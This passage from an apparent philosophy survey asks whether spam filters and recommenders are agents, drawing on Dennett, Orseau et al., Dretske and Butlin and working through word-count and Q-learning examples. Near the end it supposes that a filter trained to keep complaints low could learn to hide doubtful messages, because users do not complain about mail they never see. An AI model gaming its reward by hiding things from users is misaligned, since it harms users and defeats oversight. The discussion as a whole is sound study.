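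A second version starts with the same counts but adds the user's corrections every night. Over the spring, the user rescues seven wanted messages containing "prize" from the junk folder. The count for wanted mail rises from 5 to 12:

P(spam | "prize") = 100 / (100 + 12) = 0.893

This is just under the threshold of 0.9, so in June a copy of the job offer stays in the inbox. The user sees that experience has changed how the filter sorts mail, and that the change happened overnight, while no mail was arriving. The engineer sees that a number has changed, but the formula, the threshold and the instruction for adding corrections have not.

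| | User's level: messages and folders | Designer's level: also the counts and the code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | Interactive only: not an agent | Interactive only: not an agent |
| Self-updating filter | Interactive, autonomous and adaptive: an agent | Interactive and autonomous, but not adaptive: not an agent |

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, also contrast the user's view with the designer's. They distinguish systems by whether the table that controls them is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable, and argue that an unmodifiable table, viewed at the designer's level, sets a machine apart from a human. The fixed filter clearly has an unmodifiable table. The self-updating filter can modify its counts but not its formula or threshold.

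A recommender can appear to meet the criteria without learning anything. Suppose engineers freeze its model but give it each viewer's recent history as an input on every visit. After a week of watching cooking videos, a viewer sees more of them on her page and concludes that the system has learned her taste. Someone who counts her history as an input will see that the model is the same and its output changed because its input did.

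Autonomy has the same problem. In one of Floridi and Sanders's examples, a device that changes colour in response to changes in the room counts as autonomous if the observer cannot see what changed. If the observer can see it, the device counts as merely responding. Similarly, a recommender's front page may seem to the viewer to have changed by itself overnight, when it changed because people uploaded new videos. A system can thus meet two of the three criteria just because the observer doesn't know about some of its inputs, which seems a poor reason to call it an agent.

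### The intentional stance

Dennett's test is based on how we predict what a thing will do, not on a list of its features. He distinguishes three ways of predicting, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the laws of physics and the thing's physical state. Someone who takes the design stance predicts from what the thing is designed to do, and doesn't need to know what it is made of. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will act rationally on them.

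We use the intentional stance on people all the time. In one of Wong's examples, anyone who knows that Krisztina likes Handel can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera stages *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her brain. She might buy it online, by phone or at the box office, which involve very different physical movements. Dennett thinks that a Martian scientist who could calculate everything about her from physics would still miss what these have in common, because only someone who thinks of her as wanting to hear the opera can see it. Dennett calls such regularities "real patterns", and he thinks that a system has beliefs and desires if we need to attribute them in order to capture these patterns.

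Dennett's best-known borderline case is the thermostat. We can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes that the room is at 18 and therefore turns on the heating. We can also say that it turns on the heating whenever the temperature falls below the setting. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, observe that the two descriptions are about equally simple, which is why the thermostat is a borderline case. The intentional stance works here, but it gives us no predictions that we couldn't get from a description of the design.

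A good game-playing program is different. Orseau and colleagues cite the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The network can play at a high level even without searching through future moves. A full description of how it maps positions to moves would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and no human could use it to guess the next move. The description "It wants to win at Go" is short and would help a strong player guess well. The stance can therefore be useful for a system that only reacts to the current position.

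The intentional description is less useful for the naive Bayes filter. Someone who thinks the filter wants to keep spam out and let wanted mail in would wrongly expect the job offer to reach the inbox, while someone who knows the word counts would correctly expect it to go to junk. We could save the intentional description by adding that the filter believes anything mentioning a prize is spam, but then the prediction would come entirely from the word counts. An ordinary user doesn't know the counts, but she can predict most of what the filter does from the fact that it is built to catch spam. This is the design stance, which doesn't require attributing beliefs or desires to the filter.

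For a recommender the comparison is closer. A viewer may naturally think "It wants to keep me watching", and that often predicts well, but "it is built to show me what people like me click on" usually gives the same predictions. They can differ in a case like the sensational clip and the quieter video. A recommender that wants viewers to keep coming back should choose the quieter video, which brings more reward in total. This prediction is wrong for a contextual bandit, which will choose the clip, but right for a recommender that has learned these values by reinforcement learning. The intentional stance is worth taking when it gets cases like this right and simpler descriptions don't.

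### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned a comparison of this kind into a calculation. They call a system a device when they describe it directly by how its inputs map to its outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a goal that its outputs serve. An observer watches the system and works out how probable each kind of description makes what it did. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

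P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

The naive Bayes filter does the same thing, with "spam" and "wanted" in place of "agent" and "device".

Each probability on the right is an average over many specific descriptions. The observer gives each possible device and each possible goal a weight in advance. Averaging limits the influence of a tailor-made description, because even a device that fits the behaviour perfectly contributes little if it is one of trillions. In the agent descriptions, the system takes one of the best available steps most of the time but sometimes makes mistakes, and the observer averages over different error rates.

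The test used a small simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moved one cell at a time. Described as a device, the triangle chose each move according to its previous move and what was in the cell ahead, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. Described as an agent, it was heading for one of the four balloons. The table gives the results for six routes as negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower figure means that the description made the route less surprising.

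| Route | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

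The gap between the figures for the straight route to the magenta balloon means that the agent description made that route about 940 times as probable. The clumsy route to the blue balloon also counted as an agent's, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even a poor route was good evidence of a goal. A simple rule about turning explained the wall-following route better than a desire to avoid walls did.

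Neither description fitted the random route well, but the method still gave a probability of 0.92 that the triangle was a device, because it allows only two answers. The probability measures which description fits better, so it can be high even when both fit badly.

The route that changed direction halfway is more troubling for anyone who wants agency to be a fact about the system itself. The agent figure of 30.3 came from a model in which a system could switch goals. When the observer's model did not allow this, the figure rose to 92.1, worse than the device's 64.5. The comparison now favoured the device, although the triangle had moved in exactly the same way. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and say that the probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

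### The same comparison for filters and recommenders

A similar calculation is easy to do for a spam filter, though the experiment did not include any filters or recommenders. Suppose an observer considers two descriptions of the naive Bayes filter. The device description is that it sends messages containing "prize" to junk 99% of the time. The agent description is that it wants each message to go to the right folder and succeeds 95% of the time. Both lead to similar predictions for most mail, so most mail does little to help the observer choose between them. But when a job offer that mentions a prize goes to junk, that outcome had a probability of 0.99 under the device description and only 0.05 under the agent description. The odds are then about 20 to 1 in favour of the device description, and a second such message makes them nearly 400 to 1.

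A supporter of the agent description could again add a false belief about prizes. But in the most general version of the method, each extra bit in a description halves its initial weight. A description that combines a goal with a rule about "prize" therefore starts with less weight than the rule alone.

Large neural networks look more like agents by this method. A full description of how a system like YouTube's PLUM maps viewing histories to videos would be enormous, while "it wants the viewer to click" takes only a few words. A short goal can also replace a long list of numbers in describing a spam filter built on a language model, as it can for AlphaGo's policy network. But it would be odd if a filter became an agent merely because its workings became too complicated to write down.

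Knowing a system's goal helps an observer predict its output only if the observer can work out which output would serve that goal. This is easy on the grid, where a computer can find the shortest path to a balloon. But to predict a recommender's output from the goal of getting clicks, the observer would have to know which of millions of videos a particular person will click on, and that would take a model of the person about as good as the recommender's own.

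Orseau and colleagues deliberately leave out the design stance, which provides the most serious rival to describing a spam filter as an agent. On this stance, the filter labels messages the way people labelled similar ones in its training data. That description is as short as any description of the filter's goal, and it also predicts some of the mistakes, since we would expect errors where a wanted message resembles past spam. If the comparison included it, a neural spam filter would probably not count as an agent.

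The general version of the method also has a technical problem. An observer can redescribe any goal-seeking system as a device by adding a fixed-length program that works out the best steps. The agent description can therefore be shorter than the device description by at most the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising each description for the computing time it needs, but they warn that this could count so heavily against devices that everything looks like an agent. To offset this, they propose penalising goals more, for instance by counting their length twice. The observer cannot tell from the system's behaviour how large this extra penalty should be.

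### Agency in moving shapes

People easily see agency where there is none. Wong cites a 1944 demonstration in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers described the shapes as characters who chased, fought and hid from one another. If looking like an agent were enough to be one, the shapes would be agents.

Floridi and Sanders's criteria don't clearly exclude the shapes in the film. At a viewer's level of abstraction, the shapes respond to each other and start moving without any visible stimulus. A longer film could show a triangle "learning" to avoid a bully. The criteria would exclude the shapes only at a level of abstraction that includes the projector.

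Dennett's test does better, since an ascription passes only if it captures a pattern that other descriptions would miss. Anyone who has the film can predict every movement by looking at the next frame, so a triangle's supposed anger adds nothing. Orseau and colleagues' method did not attribute a dislike of walls to the wall-following triangle either.

But their other results show that the problem remains. The experimenter could make the triangle follow any chosen sequence of moves, so a triangle that went straight for the magenta balloon might have been a puppet. The method would still have given a probability of about 99.9% that it was an agent. In such a case the behaviour is evidence of a goal, but the goal belongs to the person who chose the route. Something similar could be true of a recommender that seems to want people to keep watching, since its operator certainly wants them to.

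### Who chooses the description?

Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, objects that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the one at which Floridi and Sanders find moral agents is too simple and artificial. If he is right, we have no way to choose between the four verdicts in the table for the two filters. The user could then say that the self-updating filter acts, and the engineer that it doesn't, without either being mistaken.

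Floridi denies that this is relativism. In his view, two people can properly compare their analyses if they use the same level, and they can rank levels by how informative, coherent or explanatory the resulting models are. He thinks a level that hides the code is appropriate for most modern software, because users usually have no access to it.

This last claim leads to strange results. X published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026. Taken literally, Floridi's reasoning suggests that the feed could have stopped being an agent for everyone who read the code, although it still worked the same way. His standards for ranking levels don't obviously favour the user's level either. The engineer's account of the seven corrections explains more than "the filter has learned" if the applicant wants to know why her job offer reached the inbox in June but not in March, and at the engineer's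 level the filter is not an agent.

Floridi has a good reply to this. At a detailed enough level, human learning is also a change of state under fixed rules, because the laws of physics don't change when someone learns to play chess. If seeing the mechanism were enough to rule out adaptability, nobody would be an agent. So the fact that an engineer can read the filter's code doesn't by itself show that the filter doesn't act. Still, a defender of the three criteria must either count both people and filters as agents or give a reason to describe people at a level where they adapt and filters at a level where they don't. The criteria alone can't supply that reason, because they apply only after someone has chosen a level.

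Dennett is in a somewhat better position. Observers can choose whichever stance they like, but they cannot choose how well their predictions turn out. If two people disagree about a recommender, they can each predict what it will do with a new video and see who is right. What remains open is how much accuracy is worth how much extra complexity, and two reasonable observers could answer that differently. (Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe discuss this general approach to agency as a form of functionalism, and other researchers have proposed causal tests that intervene on a system instead of only watching it.)

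### Looking inside after all

Wong's deeper objection is that we would stop calling a system an agent if we discovered that nothing inside it supported that description, even if its behaviour had met a strict test. Suppose that a mail filter appears to learn from its user's corrections. An engineer then finds that the corrections have no effect on it. Every night the filter installs a new list of banned words written by someone else, and these lists have matched the user's changing tastes by coincidence. We would then stop saying that the filter had learned from the user.

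A defender of the behavioural view can reply that the discovery matters because it changes how we should expect the filter to behave. If the user starts rescuing messages about chess, a filter that learns will soon let them through, while the filter with the nightly lists will not. On this reply, facts about the inside of a system are evidence about how it would behave in untried situations, and we withdrew a prediction that had never been properly tested.

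To answer this reply, Wong would need a system that behaves correctly in every possible situation but has the wrong internal workings. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine roughly like this, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. Most people feel that it would not be intelligent, however well it talked. But the table would be too large for anyone to build, and it isn't clear how much we should trust our reactions to such a machine.

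Wong's own example is ChatGPT. He cites an experiment in which people took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans. Researchers still hesitated to call such systems agents. He thinks this was partly because the systems did badly on puzzles that require abstract reasoning, and partly because nobody understood how their design produced their abilities. The first reason is now much weaker, because later models have done far better on the original version of the puzzle set he discusses. If doubts about agency continue anyway, this fits his view that people also want to know how a system works inside, though it doesn't show that they are right to want this.

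In his more recent work, Floridi resists the idea that an agent needs mental states. The title of his 2023 paper on ChatGPT and similar models describes AI as "agency without intelligence". He argues that engineers have separated the ability to complete a task successfully from the intelligence that humans would need for it. This continues the approach of *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, which defends "mind-less morality" for artificial agents. The view fits spam filters well, because a filter can sort mail faster than a person can without understanding it.

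Wong lists the 2023 paper among works that assume artificial systems can act, and this criticism seems fair. Followers of Davidson agree that a filter can sort mail without intelligence, but they deny that this sorting is an action, and success at the task doesn't settle that. A dishwasher also completes a task without intelligence. Floridi can exclude an ordinary dishwasher because it does not adapt, but a fixed filter does not adapt either, and it may sort mail as well as one that updates itself. If learning makes one filter an agent and the other not, it would help to know why, and whether it matters what the system learns from.

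## The view that outputs become actions when they are learned for their effects

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and several later papers, the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that an action is behaviour that thought controls. A creature may think and move, but it acts only if what it thinks explains how it moves. Dretske believed that thought gets this control through learning.

A rat can satisfy this account, so it is far less demanding than Davidson's. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that the account is not demanding enough, because some programs that only sort things also satisfy it. He adds that the learning must take account of an output's later effects.

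### How learning gives a state control

Dretske begins by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the distinction with a garage door that opens by itself as the day gets warmer. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. The heat is the triggering cause, which explains why the door opened when it did. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to connect the thermostat to the door, perhaps the owner's wish to let the dog out in warm weather. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske applies the distinction to a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

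Dretske thinks that a belief explains behaviour as a structuring cause. An ordinary thermostat almost illustrates this. An engineer connected its strip to the heating because the strip bends with the temperature. But that fact explains the wiring only through the engineer's beliefs and aims, so Dretske needed a case in which nobody does the wiring.

His main case is a rat that gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, some state of the rat's brain occurs whenever the light is on but doesn't make the rat press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press it while the light is on and gets food, and gradually the brain state comes to cause pressing. It gains this control because it occurs when the light is on. If the food had not depended on the light, the state would not have come to cause pressing.

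In Dretske's terms, the state indicates the light from the start, as a wide tree ring indicates a good year for growth. It comes to represent the light only once learning has made it control the lever presses because it indicates the light. From then on, its function is to indicate the light, and it can fail to do so. Dretske counts such a state as a simple belief. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) summarises his matching account of desire, on which the rat's desire for food is its tendency to form links between states and movements when those movements bring food.

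Butlin sets out the account as three conditions for an output to be an action:

1. The system has internal states of some kind that correlate with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of a certain type when it is in those states.
3. It learns this partly because the states correlate with that feature.

A particular output is then an action if one of these states causes it through the link that learning set up.

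### The filter that learned about prizes

The naive Bayes filter from the invented mailbox seems to meet all three conditions. When a message contains "prize", the program enters a state that registers the word. This state correlates with spam, since 100 of the 105 training messages that contained the word were spam. Because of this correlation, training gave the state its influence over where messages go. If "prize" had been equally common in spam and wanted mail, the word would have made no difference to the score. When a job offer that mentions a prize goes to junk, the state has failed in its function of indicating spam, so by Dretske's standard the filter apparently believed something false and acted on it.

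Someone who finds this absurd could appeal to Dretske's strictest definition of indication. Ludwig reports that, under this definition, a state indicates something only if that thing is certain given the state and some fixed background conditions. The word "prize" makes spam only 95.2% probable, so it would not indicate spam. But Lockery and Stich require only a strong correlation, and requiring certainty would exclude much of what animals learn outside a laboratory.

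A better objection is that naive Bayes is an odd sort of learner. The rat learns by pressing the lever and getting food, but the program only counts words in messages that people have labelled, and it needn't move any mail to do so. A neural network learns more like the rat. Butlin's own example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet gives each category a probability for a picture, then receives the correct label and adjusts its internal weights to make that label more likely. Some pattern of activity inside it comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and the adjustments preserve the weights that let this pattern produce the answer "panda". A neural spam filter learns its two labels in the same way.

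Dretske would not have counted these systems as agents. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible because nothing artificial is a product of learning. This is surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* had already mentioned learning in artificial neural networks. A trained network is artificial, but it learns its weights instead of having engineers choose them one by one.

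Butlin concludes that Dretske's conditions are too weak. AlexNet classifies pictures but pursues no goal, and he lists spam filters, image classifiers and translation tools as systems that do not seem to be agents. This is only an impression, which someone who thinks that filters act could dismiss. His argument is stronger when he identifies what the training of these systems lacks.

### Instrumental value

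In supervised learning, the feedback includes the correct answer, and the label AlexNet gives one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes a reward, which is only a number from which the system can't tell whether another output would have been better. The system's outputs also affect what it faces next, so it must learn to reach situations where it can get more reward.

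Butlin therefore proposes that something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. A process that includes learning has led it to match some of its outputs to its inputs.
2. This process is sensitive to instrumental value. That is, information about how inputs and outputs lead to later inputs influences the process, and the process serves to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

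An episode is a run of connected steps, such as a game or a series of visits by one person.

Butlin combines the two conditions, so that a system acts only if it learned to produce its outputs because of what they contribute to the episode. On this view, a robot programmed with an efficient route through a maze does not act, because it has learned nothing, even though each turn helps it reach the exit. AlexNet has learned, but it does not act either, because none of its outputs helps it with later ones.

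### How credit passes back to earlier outputs

With Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, this can happen without anyone telling the system which early steps were good. The system keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect if it produces output a in situation s and continues from there. Butlin describes DQN, a program that combined this method with a neural network and reached human-level performance on Atari video games. It received the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score. A move might not change the score but still be necessary for reaching the part of the game where points can be scored.

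After each step, Q-learning compares its old estimate with what has just happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

- **R** is the reward that has just arrived.
- **Q(s′, a′)** is the estimated value of the best output in the new situation, s′.
- **γ** is the discount factor on later reward.
- **Q(s, a)** is the old estimate for the output that the system has just produced.

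The first part of the formula, R + γQ(s′, a′), is a revised estimate that takes account of where the output led. The system raises or lowers its old estimate to bring it closer to the revised one.

Suppose a recommender shows a user two items in sequence. Item A earns 0.6 clicks on average and doesn't change her interests. Item B earns only 0.5, but it interests her in a new subject, and the best next item for her then earns 0.9. A supervised ranker that sorts by predicted clicks shows A first. Since her interests haven't changed, the ranker shows A again, for an average total of 1.2 clicks. A contextual bandit that has tried both items does the same. But showing B first, followed by the best next item, earns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4.

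Q-learning can learn this. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that γ is 1, each item always earns exactly its average, and the system corrects the whole error at once. All estimates start at zero. The table shows how the estimates for the first step change.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Error at first trial | 0.6 + 0 − 0 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0 − 0 = 0.5 |
| New estimate | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Error at second trial | 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.9 |
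| New estimate | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Error at third trial | 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.2 = 0 | 0.5 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 0 |

After one trial of each item, A is ahead, because the system did not yet know what the second step was worth. It has to try B again to discover its mistake. By then it has learned that the situation after B is worth 0.9, and the formula passes credit for this back to B. (Real clicks vary from person to person, so a real system would correct only a small part of the error each time.)

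If γ is zero, the middle term disappears and the system learns only immediate rewards, as a bandit does. If γ is above one third, the estimate for B ends up higher than the estimate for A. When γ is 0.2, the estimates settle at 0.72 for A and 0.68 for B, so the system still shows A even though it takes later reward into account. A bandit would show A too, but by Butlin's conditions only the Q-learning system would be acting. An output can therefore be an action even if the system gives up no immediate reward by producing it, as long as later effects influenced how the system came to produce it.

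### Which systems qualify

Butlin counts several kinds of reinforcement learning as sufficient for agency. One, R-Max, builds tables of what each output leads to and what reward to expect, then uses them to calculate a fixed number of steps ahead. Another, Monte Carlo control, plays through many complete episodes, records the total reward that followed each output, and learns to select outputs with a high average. It does not represent what its outputs lead to, but later effects still influence what it learns because they raise or lower those totals.

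Systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents on his view. They learn from reward, but their outputs don't change the situation, so there are no later effects to exploit. On a real platform, people do change in response to a contextual bandit's outputs, but its training doesn't account for this, so it doesn't seem to be an agent either. A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer is also not an agent, because it hasn't learned.

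Engineers often train a system by reinforcement learning, then freeze it so that it can no longer learn, and put it to work. Butlin holds that such a system is still an agent, though he sees some attraction in the opposite view. His reason is that an output is an action because of the process that led to it, and freezing the system does not change that process. For the same reason, a system that starts out producing random outputs is not yet an agent, and becomes one gradually as learning explains more of what it does.

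Butlin's treatment of language models bears on newer recommenders. In ordinary training, a language model predicts the next word of an existing text, and its prediction has no effect on the text that follows. When it later writes a paragraph, each word becomes part of its input, but it never learned to choose words for that effect. He concludes that models with only this training are not agents. YouTube's PLUM learned to predict people's next clicks from logs, so by the same reasoning it is not an agent either.

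OneRec is harder to classify because its training includes reinforcement learning. If such a system builds a recommendation from several code words, it might learn to choose the first for the reward it can earn once it has chosen the last. That looks like sensitivity to instrumental value, even if the training ignores the recommendation's effects on the viewer. But when Butlin discusses translation programs that compare several possible sentences, he treats each whole sentence as a single output. By that standard, the whole recommendation is the output, and whether it is an action depends on whether the training took account of its effects on what the system faces next, which can't be determined just from knowing that the system was trained with reinforcement learning.

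### Functions and goals

Butlin explains why this difference in training matters by starting from standards of success. A heart can work well or badly because its function is to pump blood, whereas a glacier cannot carve a valley well or badly. On a widely held view in the philosophy of biology, the heart has this function because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood. Learning from feedback similarly preserves the features of a system that have the right effects.

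A trained spam filter can therefore have parts with functions. The weight that connects "prize" with spam survived training because it helped to produce correct labels, and it fails in that function when it sends a job offer to junk. So people can be right to say that the filter made a mistake even if it is not an agent, just as a heart can malfunction without acting.

Goals, in Butlin's sense, belong to whole systems. A system has a goal when its learning uses information about what followed its outputs to make higher reward over an episode more likely. We can then explain why the Q-learning recommender shows B by pointing to the 0.9 available at the next step. We can't explain why the filter moved the job offer in the same way, because its training rewarded the correct label for each message, and no label helped it get the next one right.

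Butlin does not claim that the recommender has a goal in mind, as a person might. He leaves for later work the important test of whether most animals qualify as agents under the account while organs, populations and most other organisms do not. His evidence so far is that the account classifies a handful of machine learning systems plausibly and explains the classifications by a real difference in how the systems learn.

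### Searching ahead

After training, a Q-learning recommender may store only a number for each item in each situation. The 1.4 stored for item B contains no separate record of the new subject or the second step. A system with a model of its environment can represent both separately. It predicts that B will interest the user in the new subject, estimates what that situation is worth, and chooses B based on the prediction and the estimate.

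This is much closer to what Davidson required. The prediction resembles a belief that the act of showing B has a certain feature, and the value that the system gives to the result resembles a pro attitude. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Those that use a model to search ahead are also capable of a form of agency that he thinks we may reasonably call action for reasons.

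Two recent papers would exclude systems without a model. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of an agent is its ability to model what would happen if it did one thing or another. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, also require beliefs, desires and coherent action that follows from a model of the world. On either view, Q-learning's table of numbers is not enough. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues instead that a learner without a model can have intent, though it concedes that people usually associate intent with planning. "System 1" is a term from psychology for fast, automatic thinking.

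The case for the less demanding position rests partly on habit. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a textbook comparison that likens learning without a model to habit in psychology, and learning with a model to goal-directed behaviour. A person who locks her front door out of habit has surely acted, even if she didn't think about burglars. But she plans many of the other things she does, as does someone who jiggles a foot, so the example doesn't show that something with no foresight at all could be an agent.

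### Two recommenders with the same outputs

The most awkward case for Butlin's view is a system that copies another's outputs. Suppose engineers train the two-item recommender by reinforcement learning until it reliably shows B first. They record its outputs and use supervised learning to train a second system to give the same output in every situation. Then they freeze both. Both systems show B first and earn 1.4, and no user could tell them apart. Butlin accepts that only the first is an agent.

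His reason is that instrumental value affected the second system only through the examples it copied. If the log had shown A in first place, the second system would have learned to show A, regardless of the effect on later clicks. The first system's training would have corrected that mistake. This is a real difference in how the systems were trained, but it doesn't affect what either frozen system will do from now on.

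In one philosophical version of the problem, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, an exact physical copy of a living person. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the common intuition that Swampman has states with content, just as his double does, although he has no history of evolution or learning. Butlin denies that Swampman would be an agent at first. Ludwig's version is harder to dismiss because you imagine that you yourself came into existence five minutes ago. You would still explain why you opened the window by saying that you wanted fresh air. Ludwig argues that when we ask someone for her reasons, we are not asking about her distant past.

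Someone who thinks agency depends on history can point out that many ordinary properties do. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, even if no test can distinguish it from the real thing. But a coat is waterproof if it keeps out water, however the manufacturer made it. The dispute is over whether agency is more like being money or being waterproof. It is plausible that a heart's function depends on its history, but less plausible that agency does, since we normally judge whether someone is acting by what is going on now.

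Butlin argues against looking only at the present. AlexNet and DQN both turn an input into an output without much reasoning, so it is hard to distinguish them by what happens at that moment, although they produce their outputs for very different reasons. Those who require a model can reply that neither is an agent. Someone who wants to count DQN as an agent could instead require a continuing ability to learn. If B stopped interesting users in the new subject, a recommender that was still learning would return to A, while the copy would not. The drawback of this requirement is that a recommender would stop acting on the day its engineers froze it, even if its outputs stayed the same.

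Ludwig also has an objection that applies more to Dretske than to Butlin. For Dretske, a state comes to represent something only when learning gives it control over behaviour because of what it indicates. The state therefore can't represent anything until it has that control, so what it represents can't explain how it got it. In the filter's case, the old correlation between "prize" and spam explains how the state got its control, and the state's "belief" that a message is spam adds nothing to the explanation. Butlin can avoid this difficulty because his two conditions don't mention representation. He needs only to claim that later effects influenced the learning.

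### Why learning and not design?

An engineer could work out on paper that 1.4 is more than 1.2 and write a program that shows B first, and its outputs would be the same as the trained program's. Daniel Dennett raised this sort of objection against Dretske in 1991. If an internal state correlates with some feature of the world and produces suitable behaviour, why should it matter whether learning, evolution or a designer set it up that way?

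One argument for the learning requirement is that without it we would have to count thermostats and plants as agents. Dretske's example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Some internal state of the plant must vary with the season and cause the change, but it would be strange to say that thought governs the colour of its flowers. Butlin calls this argument simple but unsatisfying. He suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information its designers gave it, admits that there is more to say, and grants Dretske the point for the sake of argument.

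Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, develops the idea of independence. An agent must control what it does, which requires that the mechanism behind its behaviour be its own. Räz thinks a mechanism becomes an agent's own through learning. His example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and the defender has to get to the right place in time. The program learns what the arrows mean from which of its moves succeed, because its designers did not build this in. As it learns, control passes from the designers to the program.

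This gives some reason to treat the trained recommender differently from the engineer's written rule. But it does not help Butlin separate reinforcement learning from supervised learning. No engineer decided that "prize" should count against a message; the filter learned this from its training mail. If learning makes a mechanism the system's own, the filter's treatment of "prize" seems to be as much its own as the recommender's preference for B. Räz claims only that learning is necessary for agency, so he need not accept that the filter is an agent, but he leaves others to explain what else is necessary.

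The distinction between learning and design may also be less sharp than Dretske supposed. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to him, distinguishes between getting a new internal state that represents something and having an old state that comes to represent something. A designer could load a machine with states that are "destined" to acquire a particular meaning once the machine starts work. For example, a new mail filter might arrive with word counts from other people's mail. Its state for registering the word "prize" would exist from the start, but counts from its owner's mail would gradually outweigh the original ones, so it is hard to say when design ends and learning begins.

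### Policies and agents

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, thinks the field's vocabulary has misled people. Researchers have called whatever reinforcement learning produces an "agent" since at least 1995, long before modern neural networks. They adopted the word without first discovering that this kind of training produces planners with goals. Turner prefers "policy", the field's neutral word for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. He compares calling a policy an agent before examining it to a detective calling a suspect a criminal.

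Turner would call a system's workings agentic if they involved planning towards a goal that the system represents internally. He considered several reasons to expect reinforcement learning to produce such planning. Engineers use it for games and robots, and it can strengthen behaviour that no human could demonstrate, but he thought neither fact was strong evidence. He gave more weight to signs that animals, including humans, learn in a similar way. He leaned towards the view that reinforcement learning combines abilities a model already has and directs them at goals, but he did not think the matter was settled.

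Butlin does not rely on the label, so the complaint about vocabulary does not affect his argument. But he and Turner still disagree about cases such as the Q-learning recommender. After training, its whole policy could be two rules: show B to a new user, and then show the item worth 0.9. Following these rules involves no planning or representation of a goal, so by Turner's standard there is no reason yet to call the system agentic. Butlin's view still counts it as acting, because of how it learned that policy.

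Reinforcement learning might still produce more of what Turner is looking for. A system that is rewarded only at the end has to find the intermediate steps itself, whereas one that is given a correct label after every output has little freedom in choosing them. Representing the goal could make those steps easier to find in new situations. This is a reasonable conjecture, but researchers would have to look inside a particular system to learn whether training had produced such a representation.

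### When spammers adapt

Spam filters are less isolated from their effects than AlexNet is. When a filter starts to catch messages that mention a prize, spammers write "pr1ze" or offer a "reward", so the filter's outputs change its later inputs. Suppose a strict filter catches 95 out of 100 spam messages this week, but spammers respond and it catches only 60 out of 100 next week. A looser filter catches 85 this week and, because most spammers see no need to change their messages, 85 again next week. Over the two weeks, the strict filter catches 155 messages and the looser one catches 170.

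Ordinary supervised training favours the strict filter anyway, because it compares each output with the correct label for that message, regardless of what spammers do afterwards. Butlin writes that even if AlexNet's outputs did affect its later inputs, its learning method could not make use of this. By his account, the spam filter is therefore not an agent, though its outputs have instrumental value that a different kind of training could use.

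Retraining the filter every week does not change this. The new training mail will include "pr1ze", so the old filter's effects do reach the new one. But the training data contains only messages and their labels, and nothing in it connects the new spelling to the filter's earlier outputs. The filter therefore cannot learn to block less to keep spammers from adapting.

In another kind of feedback loop, the filter's mistakes preserve themselves. People seldom look in their junk folders, so they seldom correct the filter when it hides a job offer. If the operator treats every uncorrected message as correctly sorted, each hidden offer containing the word "prize" becomes further evidence that the word indicates spam. The rule persists because of its own effects. Butlin cites an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone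 who tries to repair it. Nobody would say that the leak has the goal of poisoning repairers. Similarly, training serves to make the filter match labels, and the lack of corrections is a by-product.

If the operator instead trained the filter by reinforcement learning to keep complaints low over several months, the filter might learn to hide doubtful messages, because people do not complain about mail they never see. The job offer would go to the same folder as before, but on Butlin's account putting it there would now be an action.

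## The view that an agent must be an individual with goals of its own

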